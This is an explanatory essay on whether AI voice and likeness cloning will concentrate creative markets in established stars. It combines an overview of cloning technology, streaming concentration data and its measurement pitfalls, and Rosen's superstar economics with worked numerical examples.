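# Will AI cloning of voices and likenesses concentrate creative markets in a few stars?

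## Voice and likeness cloning and the question about stars

Voice and likeness cloning is the use of software to make new performances in the voice or appearance of a real person. A user supplies a recording of the person and a script, melody or set of movements, and the software produces speech, song or video that the person never performed. The model that does this is called a *clone* of that person. A person's *likeness* is the set of features by which the public recognises them, including their voice. Statutes and contracts often call a clone's output a *digital replica*.

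Cloning matters economically because it removes most of the limit that working hours place on a performer's output. A film or a song can reach any number of people once it exists, but until recently somebody had to perform it first. A narrator in great demand had to turn books down, and those books went to other narrators. The extra capacity from cloning might send more of the audience and the money to performers who are already famous, or it might let lesser-known ones into markets they could not reach before.

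Performers' campaigns have focused on consent. In August 2026, more than 80 performers asked the British prime minister to make ownership of one's voice a legal right (The News International, *Hollywood stars back UK campaign against AI voice cloning*, 2026). In November, the head of the talent agency CAA urged the US Congress to pass a federal law against unauthorised replicas (Galindo, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*, 2026). Even if everyone who was cloned had consented, cloning could still concentrate creative markets in a few stars.

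### From a sample to new speech or song

*U Can't Gen This?* (2024), a survey of ways to protect data from generative AI, describes two ways to clone a voice. In voice conversion, somebody else speaks or sings, and the software replaces that person's timbre (the colour of the voice) with the target's. Text-to-speech generates the voice from written text. This second method matters more for the economics because nobody has to spend time performing.

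Developers do most of the work of cloning a voice before anyone supplies a sample of it. They train a general model on other people's speech, using 6.1 million hours of it for the compact system described in *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026). The sample then only has to supply what is particular to the target speaker. A second network reduces the sample to a short list of numbers that represents the speaker (192 numbers in ZONOS3-Mini). When the user types a text, the model generates a compressed stream of audio that fits both the words and those numbers, and a decoder turns the stream into sound.

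ElevenLabs, a commercial supplier, sells two kinds of voice clone. An instant clone leaves the general model unchanged and uses a sample of the speaker's voice as a guide each time the model generates speech. For a fine-tuned clone, which the company calls professional, the model is trained further on recordings of one speaker, which changes its parameters. ElevenLabs warns in *Voice cloning* that instant clones are less reliable when the speech differs from the sample, so a voice cloned from calm narration may sound different in an emotional scene. Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on a Turkish system in *Alania-2*. Across four speakers, fine-tuning raised the similarity between clone and person from about 0.65 to 0.77, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and the training took about two minutes.

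*SoulX-Singer* (Qian, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a short recording of a singer, new lyrics and a melody to generate singing in that voice. The melody can be either the pitch curve of an existing recording or a written score in MIDI, the format that music software uses. With a score, nobody has to sing the new song first. A score also works better when the lyrics have been rewritten, because a pitch curve from a real performance still follows the old words. Suno, a song-generating service, offers a consumer version. According to Suno's *Voices*, users upload a recording and read a phrase aloud to prove that the voice is theirs. They choose the musical style separately, so an amateur can have a country ballad in their own voice.

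The sample lengths that suppliers asked for in late 2026 vary a good deal:

| Kind of clone | Supplier | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, instant | Saygili and colleagues | 3–30 seconds; 20–30 works best |
| Speech, instant | ElevenLabs | at least 10 seconds; 1–2 minutes advised |
| Speech, fine-tuned | Saygili and colleagues | 1–5 minutes |
| Speech, fine-tuned | ElevenLabs | 30–180 minutes |
| Singing | Suno | 15 seconds to 4 minutes |

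Save Our Voices, the campaign behind the August letter, says a convincing clone needs about three seconds of audio. The Turkish service accepts samples that short, but its similarity score was 0.56 with five seconds and between 0.64 and 0.67 with twenty to thirty, so on that system, at least, three seconds produces a rough copy. Requirements this small give stars little advantage, because a beginner who lacks a star's years of clean recordings can still record half an hour in an afternoon. Equipment is not much of an obstacle either, since Clark and colleagues released their model's weights and the model runs in real time on a laptop or phone.

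### How good the copies are

Developers mostly grade voice clones by machine. One program transcribes the output and counts wrong words, and another scores how similar two voices are. The best systems get few words wrong. *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026) reports an average error of 2.5 percent on a widely used test. Similarity scores are harder to interpret. On a benchmark of 35 languages, Clark and colleagues' clones scored 81.2 out of 100 for similarity, while genuine recordings of the same speakers scored 73.8. Since a clone cannot resemble a person more than the person does, the score presumably rewards closeness to the one sample clip, while a real voice varies with the day and the microphone. Above a certain level, then, a higher score is weak evidence that an audience would accept the copy.

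Human listeners give lower ratings. In *No-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026), a study of how well cloning serves queer and transgender voices, average ratings of similarity to the original ranged from about 40 to about 75 across six systems. One system's average differed by 19 points between the two groups of speakers. Some of these systems now have newer versions, so the absolute ratings may understate what is possible now. The unevenness between voices, though, fits ElevenLabs's own advice that instant cloning has most trouble with very unusual voices and with accents scarce in its training data. ElevenLabs, which sells fine-tuned clones, describes them as "virtually indistinguishable" from the speaker.

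Language matters to both sides of the argument about stars because a performer who can work in any language has a far larger market. ElevenLabs offers more than 90 languages. *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) reports similarity above 72 percent in all 11 languages it tested, with the voice sample and output in the same language. Cloning a voice from one language into another is harder. When Saygili and colleagues made Turkish speech from English recordings, similarity dropped to 0.41, though a larger model of theirs reached 0.64.

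### Faces

Earlier programs for faces changed very little of the picture. *Wav2Lip* redraws only the mouth to fit a new soundtrack, and *SadTalker* works out expressions and head movements for a three-dimensional model of the face. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes newer programs that generate the whole moving portrait from audio, including some that add hands and gestures, starting from a single reference image. Other programs use a sequence of body movements instead of audio, so one person's dancing can animate another person's image.

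A single photograph shows what somebody looks like but not how they talk, so *Avatar V* (2026) starts from a short video of the person. Its developers trained it specifically on talking style and the small, fleeting expressions that make a face familiar. The system first produces a still image of the person in a new setting and then animates that image. Live use is also possible. *Vidu S1* (2026) describes a system that needs one image, an audio clip and a written instruction, and its developers tested it in real time on a consumer graphics card.

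In long videos, the cloned face used to drift away from the original. *Avatar-Forever* (2026) shows a face holding steady for more than eleven minutes, though at 768 by 512 pixels, well below cinema resolution. Viewers in its blind test gave the results an overall score of 76 out of 100. Single models are also starting to handle both voice and face. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) adds a cloned voice to programs that generate sound and picture together.

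### What is a clone and what is not

Unlike a recording, which repeats one performance, a clone represents a person's voice or face in general, so it can produce lines that the person never spoke.

A human impersonator can also deliver new lines in a famous voice, and forgers relied on this for years. The Economist's *Performance anxiety* (2018) describes fake videos of Barack Obama and Donald Trump in which impersonators supplied the voices. But an impersonator also has limited hours and charges a fee, so output is still constrained.

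An AI imitation of a style copies the chord changes, subject matter and kinds of arrangement a singer favours. If the voice on the track is not a particular person's, the track is not a clone, even if its style plainly comes from one artist. The distinction is not perfectly clean, because a good clone copies pauses, breathing and hesitations as well as timbre, and these are part of what people call style.

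A generic synthetic voice does not imitate any identifiable person. Saygili and colleagues generated 2,752 such voices from written descriptions, and the two voices that came with their system are also generic. The visual counterpart is Tilly Norwood, an "entirely synthetic actress" whom a company presented at the Zurich Film Festival in 2025. The American actors' union replied that she was a computer-generated character trained on the work of countless professionals (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026, *Dream Machine*). Generic voices and faces compete with working performers for jobs, but they don't let existing stars appear in more places, so their spread is separate from the question about clones.

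### The two predictions

The Economist argued in 2023 that AI would make the biggest celebrities bigger still, by putting them in all markets and all formats at all times. It called such a person an "omnistar". The argument is that stars are in demand for more work than they have time to do. Makers of phone games and publishers of minor audiobooks might well like a famous voice, but they hire an unknown because the famous person has no time or charges too much. A clone takes hardly any of the star's time, so the star can accept any number of small jobs that would otherwise go to unknowns. In 2018 The Economist had predicted something similar for digital actors, foreseeing "fewer opportunities for newcomers".

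Rubenfeld's *Will AI Disrupt Taylor Swift?* independently reaches the same view by analogy with chess. Computers play chess far better than people, but almost nobody watches them, while the audience for human players has boomed. Rubenfeld argues that if audiences want people, AI will serve the people they already want, and the biggest names will use it to extend their reach. The argument appears on a personal blog, and the analogy is imperfect because chess fans want a human who is really playing, while a clone's output is a performance that the human did not give.

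Ormerod cautions in *The economics of superstars* that a market full of stars does not by itself show that cloning has had any effect. The arts were extremely unequal long before AI, for reasons that the economist Sherwin Rosen set out in 1981.

The opposing prediction is that cloning will help little-known performers more than stars, because it lets them afford what stars could already pay for. A little-known narrator who wanted to sell a book in ten languages used to need ten narrators or ten translators and a lot of studio time, and so stayed in one language. With a clone, the same narrator can offer all ten languages, record a video game's thousands of short lines, or bid for jobs too small to cover the price of a studio. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v5.5 AI model with voice capture and personalization features* quotes Suno making a popular version of this case for its own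 product, that everyone carries a voice and most people never sing or share it with the world. The composer Holly Herndon went further with Holly+, a tool that Prospect describes as letting other performers sing in her voice.

Both predictions assume that performers control their own clones. But Rottenberg reported in the Los Angeles Times that a quick search turns up unofficial copies of the voice of the comedian Kevin Hart, one of the most visible entertainers. Being everywhere used to give Hollywood stars security, but when strangers make the copies, a star may earn nothing from the extra exposure.

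The two sides agree that a performer's hours will matter less. They disagree about whether stars' lack of time or small performers' lack of money did more to shape the market. Audiences also have limited time, which cloning doesn't increase. If people already have more to hear and watch than they can get through, new work from stars and newcomers competes for the same attention, and a performer may gain less from being available in ten languages than from being known in one.

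### Whose voice is used, and who is paid

"Bigger stars" can mean two things. *Concentration of use* is the share of listening, viewing or commissions that goes to the most used performers. *Concentration of income* is the share of the money that goes to the best paid. The two often move together but don't have to.

In an invented market, publishers commission 100 audiobooks a year and pay the narrator $1,000 for each. One famous narrator reads ten and ninety others read one apiece, so the star has 10 percent of both the books and the income. A clone then lets the star's voice take 60 of the 100 books. If the fee stays at $1,000, the star's share of the income also rises to 60 percent. If publishers instead pay only $100 for each book the clone reads, and it reads all 60, the star collects $6,000 while the forty remaining narrators collect $40,000. The star's voice is then on 60 percent of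 the books but earns only 13 percent of the income, and the star makes $4,000 less than before the clone existed.

The opposite can also happen. If the star still narrates only ten books but can now charge $10,000 for each because no other famous human voice is available, the star's share of use stays at 10 percent while their share of income rises to 53 percent.

Who may use a voice, and at what price, depends largely on rights of publicity and licences. A *right of publicity* is a person's legal right to control the commercial use of their name, voice or appearance. A *licence* is permission to use something that another person controls, usually for a fee and within agreed limits. Even when a performer gives permission, use of their voice can spread without a fee. On Suno, only the owner of a voice can generate songs with it, but according to Suno's *Voices FAQ*, the voice can appear in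 other people's tracks once the owner publishes a song and allows remixes.

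## How concentrated music streaming already is, and how to measure it

Streaming services log every play, so their data provide a good baseline. If cloning concentrates music further, the change should appear in their figures. But some common measures of concentration rise whenever people upload more recordings, even if nobody plays them. Cloning makes recordings cheaper to produce, so a researcher using those measures could conclude that cloning had helped stars when it had only added recordings to the catalogue.

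### Four measures of concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the share of streams that goes to the top 1 percent of artists. A similar measure is the share that goes to a fixed number of artists, such as the ten most played.

The *Gini coefficient* measures how unequally streams are divided across all artists. It is based on a curve showing the share of all streams that goes to the least-played 10 percent of artists, the least-played 20 percent, and so on. If every artist had the same number of streams, the curve would be a straight diagonal. In practice it sags below the diagonal, and the Gini coefficient is the area between the two divided by the whole area under the diagonal. It runs from 0, when all artists have equal shares, to almost 1, when one artist has every stream.

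The *Herfindahl index*, which competition authorities use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market, is the sum of the squared market shares. If ten artists each have a tenth of the streams, the index is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally popular artists that would produce the same index, here ten.

Suppose a service has 1,000 artists. The ten most played each get 5 percent of streams, the next ten each get 0.8 percent, and the other 980 share the remaining 42 percent equally. Then 1,000 newcomers upload songs that nobody plays.

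| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 1 percent | 50% | 58% |
| Share of the top ten artists | 50% | 50% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Herfindahl index | 0.026 | 0.026 |

Listening hasn't changed, but the top 1 percent is now twenty artists instead of ten, so it includes the next ten artists and their 8 percent of plays. The Gini coefficient rises even more, because doubling the number of artists by adding ones with no plays halves its distance from 1.

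The two stable measures also have weaknesses. The top ten's share doesn't show how streams are divided among all the other artists. It can also stay at 50 percent while the number of artists with a real audience grows tenfold, even though the top ten are then a much smaller fraction of those artists. Small artists barely affect the Herfindahl index, because squaring a tiny share makes it negligible. None of the four measures shows whether the same ten people stay at the top year after year, which a newcomer might care about more than the size of their share.

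The Gini coefficient can also understate inequality if people who lose their work are left out of the count. In the invented audiobook market, the star's clone narrated 60 of the 100 books at $100 each, and fifty narrators lost their only commission. The Gini coefficient for income was 0.09 before the clone. Afterwards it is 0.11 among the 41 narrators who still have work, but 0.60 if the fifty without work are included. The Herfindahl index is the same whether or not they are included. It is 0.36 for books and 0.04 for income, so it does show that use is more concentrated than income.

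A published Gini coefficient needs a description of who or what it counts. For example, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a coefficient of 0.87 for how a model from the streaming service Deezer distributed its recommendations. That figure would be higher if the catalogue included more songs that the model never recommends.

### Tracks

The best-known streaming figures are for tracks. In its *Year-End Music Report*, Luminate, which supplies data for the Billboard charts, counted 5.1 trillion audio streams worldwide in 2025 across 253 million tracks. About 88 percent of the tracks had 1,000 plays or fewer, including about 55 million with none, while 541,000 tracks, or 0.2 percent, had 49 percent of the streams.

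Those 541,000 tracks each had between 1 million and 50 million plays. About 12,300 others had more, and they would add 19 percent of listening even if each had only the minimum for its tier. So roughly 553,000 tracks had at least 68 percent of all listening.

Streaming services received an average of 106,000 new tracks a day in 2025, up from 99,000 the year before. The major record companies and their distribution arms supplied 3.8 percent of them, down from 8 percent. The rest came from independent labels and people releasing their own music, some of it AI-generated. According to Luminate, tracks with 100 plays or fewer made up 86 percent of the catalogue's growth.

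The effect in the invented example also appears in Luminate's data, on a very large scale. The 224 million tracks with 1,000 plays or fewer together had less than 1 percent of all streams. Excluding them shrinks the top 1 percent from 2.5 million tracks to about 290,000. Based on the lower limits of Luminate's tiers, the top 1 percent's share of streams then falls by more than ten percentage points, even though the remaining tracks account for over 99 percent of listening.

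Track counts also don't measure what artists earn. An amateur's only song and a star's forgotten B-side each count as one track. An artist's plays can also come from dozens of tracks, as Morgan Wallen's do. *Scared Hitless?* (Ingham, 2026) puts the ten biggest songs of 2025 in the United States at 5.95 billion audio streams combined. Luminate counted 6.05 billion for Wallen's album *I'm the Problem*.

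A track's share of plays can differ from its share of payments. A play by a paying subscriber earns more than a play on a free service with advertising, and since 2024 Spotify has paid nothing for tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays in twelve months. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Music streaming platforms now host quarter of a BILLION tracks* (2026), Spotify said when it introduced the rule that tracks above the threshold made up 99.5 percent of its streams. The rule therefore redirected little money, but under it most of the catalogue earns nothing on Spotify.

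The majors' 3.8 percent share of deliveries is likewise a poor guide to their earnings. In Britain the three major labels had over 70 percent of streams, according to the Competition and Markets Authority's 2022 *Music Streaming Executive Summary*. That figure, too, describes companies rather than artists, and a label with a large market share could have one superstar or ten thousand modest sellers.

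### Artists

Figures for artists come closer to measuring incomes, but they depend just as much on who is counted. About 13 million people have uploaded at least one track to Spotify, and nearly 8 million of them have released fewer than ten songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *80 artists generated $10M+ each from Spotify last year* (2026). Spotify estimates that only 250,000 are professionals or aspire to be. In 2025, 81,100 artists generated more than $10,000 in royalties on the service. That is 0.6 percent of everyone who has uploaded a track, or about 32 percent of the professional and aspiring artists.

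Spotify has an obvious interest in the second figure. Its estimate of 250,000 is roughly midway between two counts: artists with at least ten songs and 10,000 monthly listeners, and artists who listed a concert or online event. Requiring 10,000 listeners leaves out artists who haven't already had some success. But 13 million is no better as a count of people trying to make a living from music, since around half of those who uploaded in 2025 were first-time uploaders.

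For some years the standard figure in Britain came from the CMA's *Music and streaming final report* of November 2022, which found that the top 0.4 percent of artists had over 60 percent of streams in 2020. The number of artists releasing music rose from 200,000 in 2014 to 400,000 in 2020, so comparing the top 0.4 percent in those two years would compare 800 artists with 1,600.

The most detailed evidence comes from Germany. *Vergütung im deutschen Markt für Musikstreaming* (Costas and Vonderau, 2025), a study funded by the federal government, analysed sales and streaming data from 2001 to 2023. It identified 5.4 million artists whose music was available in Germany in 2023. The top 0.1 percent brought in over 75 percent of the streaming revenue, while 68 percent of the artists brought in less than one euro.

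In a separate analysis of 55,768 established artists, most of whom had reached an album chart in Germany, Austria or Switzerland, the top 0.1 percent had just over 12 percent of the group's streaming revenue. The gap between 75 and 12 percent comes largely from the size of the groups. The top 0.1 percent is about 5,400 artists in the group of 5.4 million and 56 in the established group.

The same market looks far less concentrated by the other measures. In the study's revenue ranking, the ten highest earners had about 3.7 percent of streaming revenue, and the top earner had 0.54 percent. If no artist has more than 0.54 percent, the Herfindahl index cannot exceed 0.0054, the level of a market split equally among at least 185 artists. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 0.18. By that standard, no artist comes close to dominating German music streaming, even though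 more than two-thirds of the artists in it earn less in a year than the price of a coffee.

Two lobby groups have drawn opposite conclusions from this study by citing different figures. The musicians' association PRO MUSIK cites the 75 percent that went to the top 0.1 percent. *Stellungnahme Vergütung im deutschen Markt für Musikstreaming* (2026), from the digital industry's association Bitkom, points out that more than twice as many artists now earn above the tax-free allowance (the income on which Germans pay no tax) as in 2002, in the age of the CD. In Costas and Vonderau's data, the number rose from 5,758 to 13,181, counting all formats. But the number of artists with at least one euro of revenue rose from about 64,000 to 1.8 million, so the proportion above the allowance fell from 9 percent to 0.7 percent. That proportion is of limited use to somebody deciding whether to try music as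 a career, because the 1.8 million plainly include people who aren't trying to make it one.

These figures measure revenue, which differs from artists' income. Streaming services keep about 30 percent, labels take a share that depends on the contract, and bands divide what is left. Costas and Vonderau had no contracts to examine. A star can probably bargain for a larger cut than a beginner, which would make income more concentrated than revenue. Streaming revenue follows use fairly closely because most services divide the money in proportion to plays. In the audiobook example, the star's fee per book could collapse while the star's voice spread, but a singer whose share of plays rises gets a larger share of the royalties.

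### Whether the top artists are pulling away

Spotify's annual payout data are the most recent evidence on artists. Spotify (2026) paid out more than $11 billion in 2025, and it reports how many artists generated more than various amounts:

| Royalties in the year | Artists in 2017 | Artists in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Over $1,000 | 91,200 | 303,200 |
| Over $10,000 | 23,400 | 81,100 |
| Over $100,000 | 4,300 | 13,800 |
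| Over $1 million | 460 | 1,540 |
| Over $5 million | 50 | 230 |
| Over $10 million | 10 | 80 |

The number of artists grew fastest at the highest earnings threshold, eightfold against a little over threefold at most of the others, as Music Business Worldwide notes. But the number above a fixed dollar threshold can rise because royalties grew overall, even if the top artists' share didn't. Fifty artists earned more than $5 million in 2017. If everyone's royalties had doubled, all fifty would have passed $10 million, and the number above that threshold would have risen fivefold with no change in anyone's share.

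The same doubling would have had far less effect on the number of artists above $10,000. Even a tenfold rise for everybody would only have taken that number from 23,400 in 2017 to 91,200, and the actual figure for 2025 was 81,100. So royalties at around 80,000th place must have grown roughly eightfold, while those at 80th place grew about threefold, based on interpolation between Spotify's 2017 figures. Spotify's comparison by rank shows the same pattern. Royalties for the 100,000th-ranked artist went from about $350 in 2015 to more than $7,300 in 2025, three times the growth for the tenth-ranked artist.

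So the gap has narrowed within the top 100,000. Spotify chose which numbers to publish, and left out the share of payouts that goes to its top ten or top hundred artists. But the table shows that the 80 artists above $10 million had at least 7 percent of the money, and the 1,540 above $1 million had at least a quarter. A narrower gap also doesn't make the typical artist richer. Infinite Catalog's *Louder & Clearer 2026* (2026), a newsletter's analysis of the same data, calculates that the average payout fell by 0.7 percent in a year, because the number of artists sharing the money grew slightly faster than the money.

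In the German figures, the top 0.1 percent of established artists kept a similar share of streaming revenue every year from 2014 to 2023. The number of established artists in streaming grew over that period, so the top 0.1 percent included more people by the end. If anything, the share going to a fixed number of top artists fell slightly. The group of established artists leaves out almost everyone who never reached a chart, and Costas and Vonderau warn against using it to draw conclusions about the whole market.

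The evidence on individual songs also depends on the measure. Ingham finds that the ten biggest hits in the United States had 0.42 percent of audio streams in 2025, about half their share in 2019, partly because people are playing more old music. In Germany, though, the share of streaming revenue going to the top 0.1 percent of tracks rose to around 60 percent by 2023. Costas and Vonderau themselves attribute the stronger superstar effect in streaming mainly to the arrival of more artists, especially amateurs, which is what the upload distortion would produce.

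Music Business Worldwide's *If your music strategy is quick hits on the US charts* (2025) attributes the hits' decline to listeners spreading their plays over more tracks by more artists. The same publication's *The Empire Strikes Back* (2026) gives the growth of a "middle class" of artists, well below the global top 100, as one reason the major labels lost share on Spotify over a decade, before recovering a little in 2025. According to Spotify, more than 80 percent of the artists who generated over $1 million in 2025 had never had a song in its global daily top 50, which fits this account.

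Even so, reaching that middle class may be getting harder. Mulligan (2026), in *Atomised concentration*, observes that the smallest independents are finding it harder to reach a viable size even as the majors lose share. In the United States, Luminate's *Midyear Report* (2026) shows independent distributors gaining among moderately played tracks but holding only about 5 percent of streams among tracks with 100 million to 500 million plays. Independent distribution is only a rough proxy for obscurity, however. Luminate cautions that Morgan Wallen's catalogue moved from independent to major distribution in 2024, when he was already well known.

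### The long tail and the blockbuster

Economists and business writers were debating how online markets affect stars well before streaming became dominant. In *The Long Tail*, a 2004 Wired article, Chris Anderson argued that shops stock hits because shelf space is limited. An online store can list everything, and he expected the small sales of many obscure titles to add up to a market that could rival the hits.

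Some of the early evidence came from books. *Consumer Surplus in the Digital Economy* (2003), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Yu Hu and Michael Smith, estimated that about 40 percent of Amazon's book sales were of titles outside its top 100,000, which is more titles than a large bookshop would carry. *Goodbye Pareto Principle, Hello Long Tail* (2011), by Brynjolfsson, Hu and Duncan Simester, compared a clothing retailer's website with its printed catalogue. Both offered the same goods, but sales through the website were less concentrated. The paper therefore attributes the lower concentration of online sales partly to search and recommendation tools, which help people find obscure products, and not only to wider choice.

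Anita Elberse of Harvard Business School disagreed. In *Should You Invest in the Long Tail?* (2008), Elberse examined plays on Rhapsody, an early subscription service, and found that the top 1 percent of tracks had 32 percent of plays and the top 10 percent had 78 percent. Elberse also argued that offering more obscure titles would not make people prefer them. People who consume little mostly choose hits, and those who try obscure titles are heavy consumers who also know the hits and tend to like them better. Elberse advised entertainment companies to keep investing in a few likely blockbusters.

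Anderson and Elberse disagreed partly about measurement. Anderson replied that Elberse had defined hits as a percentage of the catalogue. On a service with more than a million tracks, the top 1 percent is over 10,000 tracks. Anderson preferred to start from the number of titles a physical shop could stock and measure how much demand lay beyond it. This is a fixed-number measure, like the one for Amazon's books.

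By 2025 the catalogue was much larger, and Luminate's figures can be used to test both views. The most extreme version of the long tail has failed, since the 224 million least played tracks attract less than 1 percent of listening. Even if a shop could have stocked the 553,000 most played tracks, the rest would account for less than a third of streams. Elberse was right that hits would not fade. But the ten biggest songs have a tiny and shrinking share of American listening, and thousands of artists whom most people have never heard of generate six-figure royalties. The growth has come between the hits and the far end of the tail, and neither view describes that middle range very well.

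*Changing Their Tune*, a 2018 study by Hannes Datta, George Knox and Bart Bronnenberg, tracked individuals' listening before and after they took up streaming. This comes closer to isolating the effect of streaming than figures for the whole market, which also reflect everything else that changed in the same years. New users played much more music and a wider variety of it. The effect faded over the following months but was still substantial after half a year. New users also discovered more new music, and they replayed the average discovery less but their best discoveries more.

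This is probably because people who buy music have to pay for an unfamiliar album before they know whether it is any good, while subscribers lose only a few minutes by trying it. Subscriptions have therefore already removed one obstacle for unknown performers, so cloning would not help them by removing it. People who let software log their listening are probably keener on music than most, so the effect on an average subscriber may be smaller.

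More variety for each listener doesn't guarantee a more even market. If a thousand people all start listening to the same ten new artists, each person's listening becomes more varied, but those ten artists may end up with a larger share of all plays.

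## Why small differences in talent can bring very large incomes

Differences in talent between performers are probably much smaller than the differences in their incomes. In the *superstar effect*, small differences in talent or fame produce very large differences in audience and income. Sherwin Rosen gave the standard explanation in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), which makes two assumptions, one about what audiences want and one about how performers reach them.

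### Quality, quantity and the size of the audience

Rosen assumed that quantity can't easily make up for quality, which economists call imperfect substitution. Hearing several mediocre singers in a row doesn't add up to hearing one great singer. If a surgeon saves 10 percent more lives than other surgeons, most patients would pay more than 10 percent extra for that surgeon. Schulze explains in *Superstars*, a handbook entry on the theory, that Rosen built this into the model by assuming each performance costs the buyer something besides the ticket, and that this extra cost is the same whether the performance is good or bad.

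Buyers give up time as well as money to attend a performance, so a small improvement in quality can raise the ticket price by a larger percentage. Suppose a concert takes $20 worth of somebody's time and the ticket costs $10, for a total of $30. A concert that is 10 percent better justifies a total that is 10 percent higher, or $33. The time is still worth $20, so the ticket price can rise from $10 to $13, an increase of 30 percent. In symbols, the price of a performance of quality *z* is *vz* − *s*, where *s* is the value of the buyer's time and *v* is the combined value of the time and money that buyers give up for each unit of quality.

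Higher prices alone would not produce enormous incomes. If every singer performed to the same number of people, the singer with the $13 ticket would earn only 30 percent more than the one with the $10 ticket. Rosen also assumes *joint consumption*, meaning that a performance takes the performer about the same effort however large the audience. Better performers can then charge more and reach more people.

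Diseconomies of scale keep the best performer from serving everybody. A *diseconomy of scale* is anything that makes serving more customers harder or more expensive, or makes the product worse. A performer may find the tenth concert in a week more exhausting than the first. A bigger audience may also make the performance worse for everyone in it. Rosen remarked that a concert is better in a hall of moderate size than in Yankee Stadium.

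### Three worked examples

Talent has no natural unit, so "twice the talent" here means audiences would pay twice as much for the same seat. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose buyers' time costs nothing, so price is proportional to quality.

In the first example, the performer's total cost rises with the square of the number of tickets sold. A performer with talent *q* who sells *m* tickets earns *qm* − *m*²/2 after costs, which is largest when *m* equals *q*. A performer with twice the talent therefore sells twice as many tickets at twice the price and earns four times as much after costs.

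In the other two examples, extra tickets cost the performer nothing, but a larger crowd makes the performance worse. Rosen's figures follow if the quality that the audience experiences is *q* − (*m*/*q*)^*b*. The second term is the damage from crowding, which is smaller for better performers, and *b* sets how fast it grows with the size of the audience. An audience four times as large does four times the damage if *b* is 1, but only twice the damage if *b* is 1/2.

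With *b* = 1, revenue is *m*(*q* − *m*/*q*), which is largest when *m* = *q*²/2. A performer with twice the talent therefore attracts four times the audience. At that audience size, crowding halves every performer's quality, so the more talented one still charges twice the price and earns eight times as much. With *b* = 1/2, doubling talent brings eight times the audience and sixteen times the earnings.

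| Limit on the performer | Audience | Price | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of seats | same | × 2 | × 2 |
| Costs rise with the square of sales | × 2 | × 2 | × 4 |
| Crowding, *b* = 1 | × 4 | × 2 | × 8 |
| Crowding, *b* = 1/2 | × 8 | × 2 | × 16 |

Each row compares a performer with one who has half the talent. In every row, the more talented performer charges twice the price, so the differences between rows come entirely from audience size. The multiple keeps growing as the crowding problem gets milder, and with *b* = 1/4 it would be 64.

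These multiples compare two performers in the same market, so they don't mean that the better one's income rises sixteenfold when a limit weakens. If all performers can reach more people, the supply of entertainment grows and the price of any given quality falls. The best performers can make up for lower prices with larger audiences. The audiences of less talented performers grow less, so they may lose money, and some leave the profession.

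### If nothing limits the best performer

Even a star with no limits at all would not earn an unlimited amount. In Rosen's analysis of this case, one seller serves the whole market, but competition from the runner-up holds down the price.

Suppose every publisher in the invented audiobook market values a reading by the famous narrator at $1,000 and one by the runner-up at $950, and both narrators can produce any number of extra readings with no effort. The runner-up would then accept any fee above zero. Publishers could therefore gain almost $950 a book by hiring the runner-up, so the star can't charge more than about $50 without losing them.

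The star now narrates all 100 books and earns $5,000, half of what ten books used to bring in. The star receives all of the narrators' income, but that total has fallen from $100,000 to $5,000. Publishers keep the difference or pass it on to listeners.

The star's $5,000 is a *rent*, income above the minimum a person would accept to do the work. In the limiting case, the rent is the gap in value to each buyer between the star and the nearest rival, multiplied by the number of buyers. With 100 million buyers, an advantage of only 50 cents is worth $50 million. But if an equally good performer is waiting to enter the market, the gap and the rent are both zero.

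Adler (2005) points out in *Stardom and Talent* that Rosen's theory therefore allows for a star who is poor even though everybody listens to them. A star who is far better than everyone else can instead set a high price and serve only the people willing to pay it. Adler concludes that, under Rosen's theory, a star who is both extremely popular and extremely rich must be better than the rest by just the right amount.

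The economists Lex Borghans and Loek Groot made a related objection in 1998, which Adler retells with two performers and two listeners. Each listener values performer A at $1 and performer B at $2. Without copying, each performer can serve one listener, so A earns $1 and B earns $2. Once copying is free, B can serve both listeners but has to charge each of them only $1, because A would undercut any higher price. B now has the whole audience instead of half, and all of the income instead of two-thirds, but still earns $2.

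That exact tie comes from the numbers in the example. If there are as many listeners as performers, free copying makes the star richer when the gap between first and second place is wider than the average gap in the ranking, and poorer when it is narrower. A narrower gap seems likely in a crowded field, where many performers are nearly as good as the best.

All this depends on performers being able to undercut one another. On a streaming service, a subscriber pays the same monthly fee whichever tracks they play, so a rival who is just as good can't offer a discount. If listeners slightly prefer one singer, that singer gets more plays without accepting a lower rate for each. Performers who negotiate their fees, such as narrators and actors, can be undercut, so they face a much greater risk of being popular but poor.

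### Disagreement about who is best

No real entertainment market has only one seller, not even streaming, where subscribers pay nothing extra for another play. Rosen's model ranks all performers on a single scale of quality and leaves out people's taste for variety. Someone who thinks one singer is the best will still want to hear others. Schulze observes that there are far more film stars and famous rock bands than the model predicts.

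People also disagree about quality. Rosen acknowledged in a footnote that when buyers rank performers differently, the market is less concentrated. If half the audience prefers one singer and half prefers another, both can be stars even if neither has any limit on output. Disagreement can also protect their incomes, because each has fans who won't switch to the other for a small discount.

Rosen also expected stars to benefit because buyers differ in how much time and trouble each purchase takes them. In his model, the buyers who face the most trouble choose the best performers. For example, somebody who knows little about jazz would rather go to one excellent concert than search out five fair ones. As these buyers compete for the few best performers, prices rise more and more steeply with talent, in what mathematicians call a convex curve.

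Critics have questioned that result because in some markets the best artists may be unable to charge much more than the rest. This can happen when the main buyers of the best work are connoisseurs and there aren't many of them. Picasso, for example, sold connoisseurs large numbers of engravings at prices that look low for someone so famous.

The result follows from Rosen's assumptions. He assumes buyers can always trade quantity for quality, so if prices flattened out near the top, buyers would skip the artists in the middle. Those artists would have to cut their prices until the price curve steepened again. This assumption is weak because a collector who wants a particular Picasso print isn't choosing between one good print and five worse ones.

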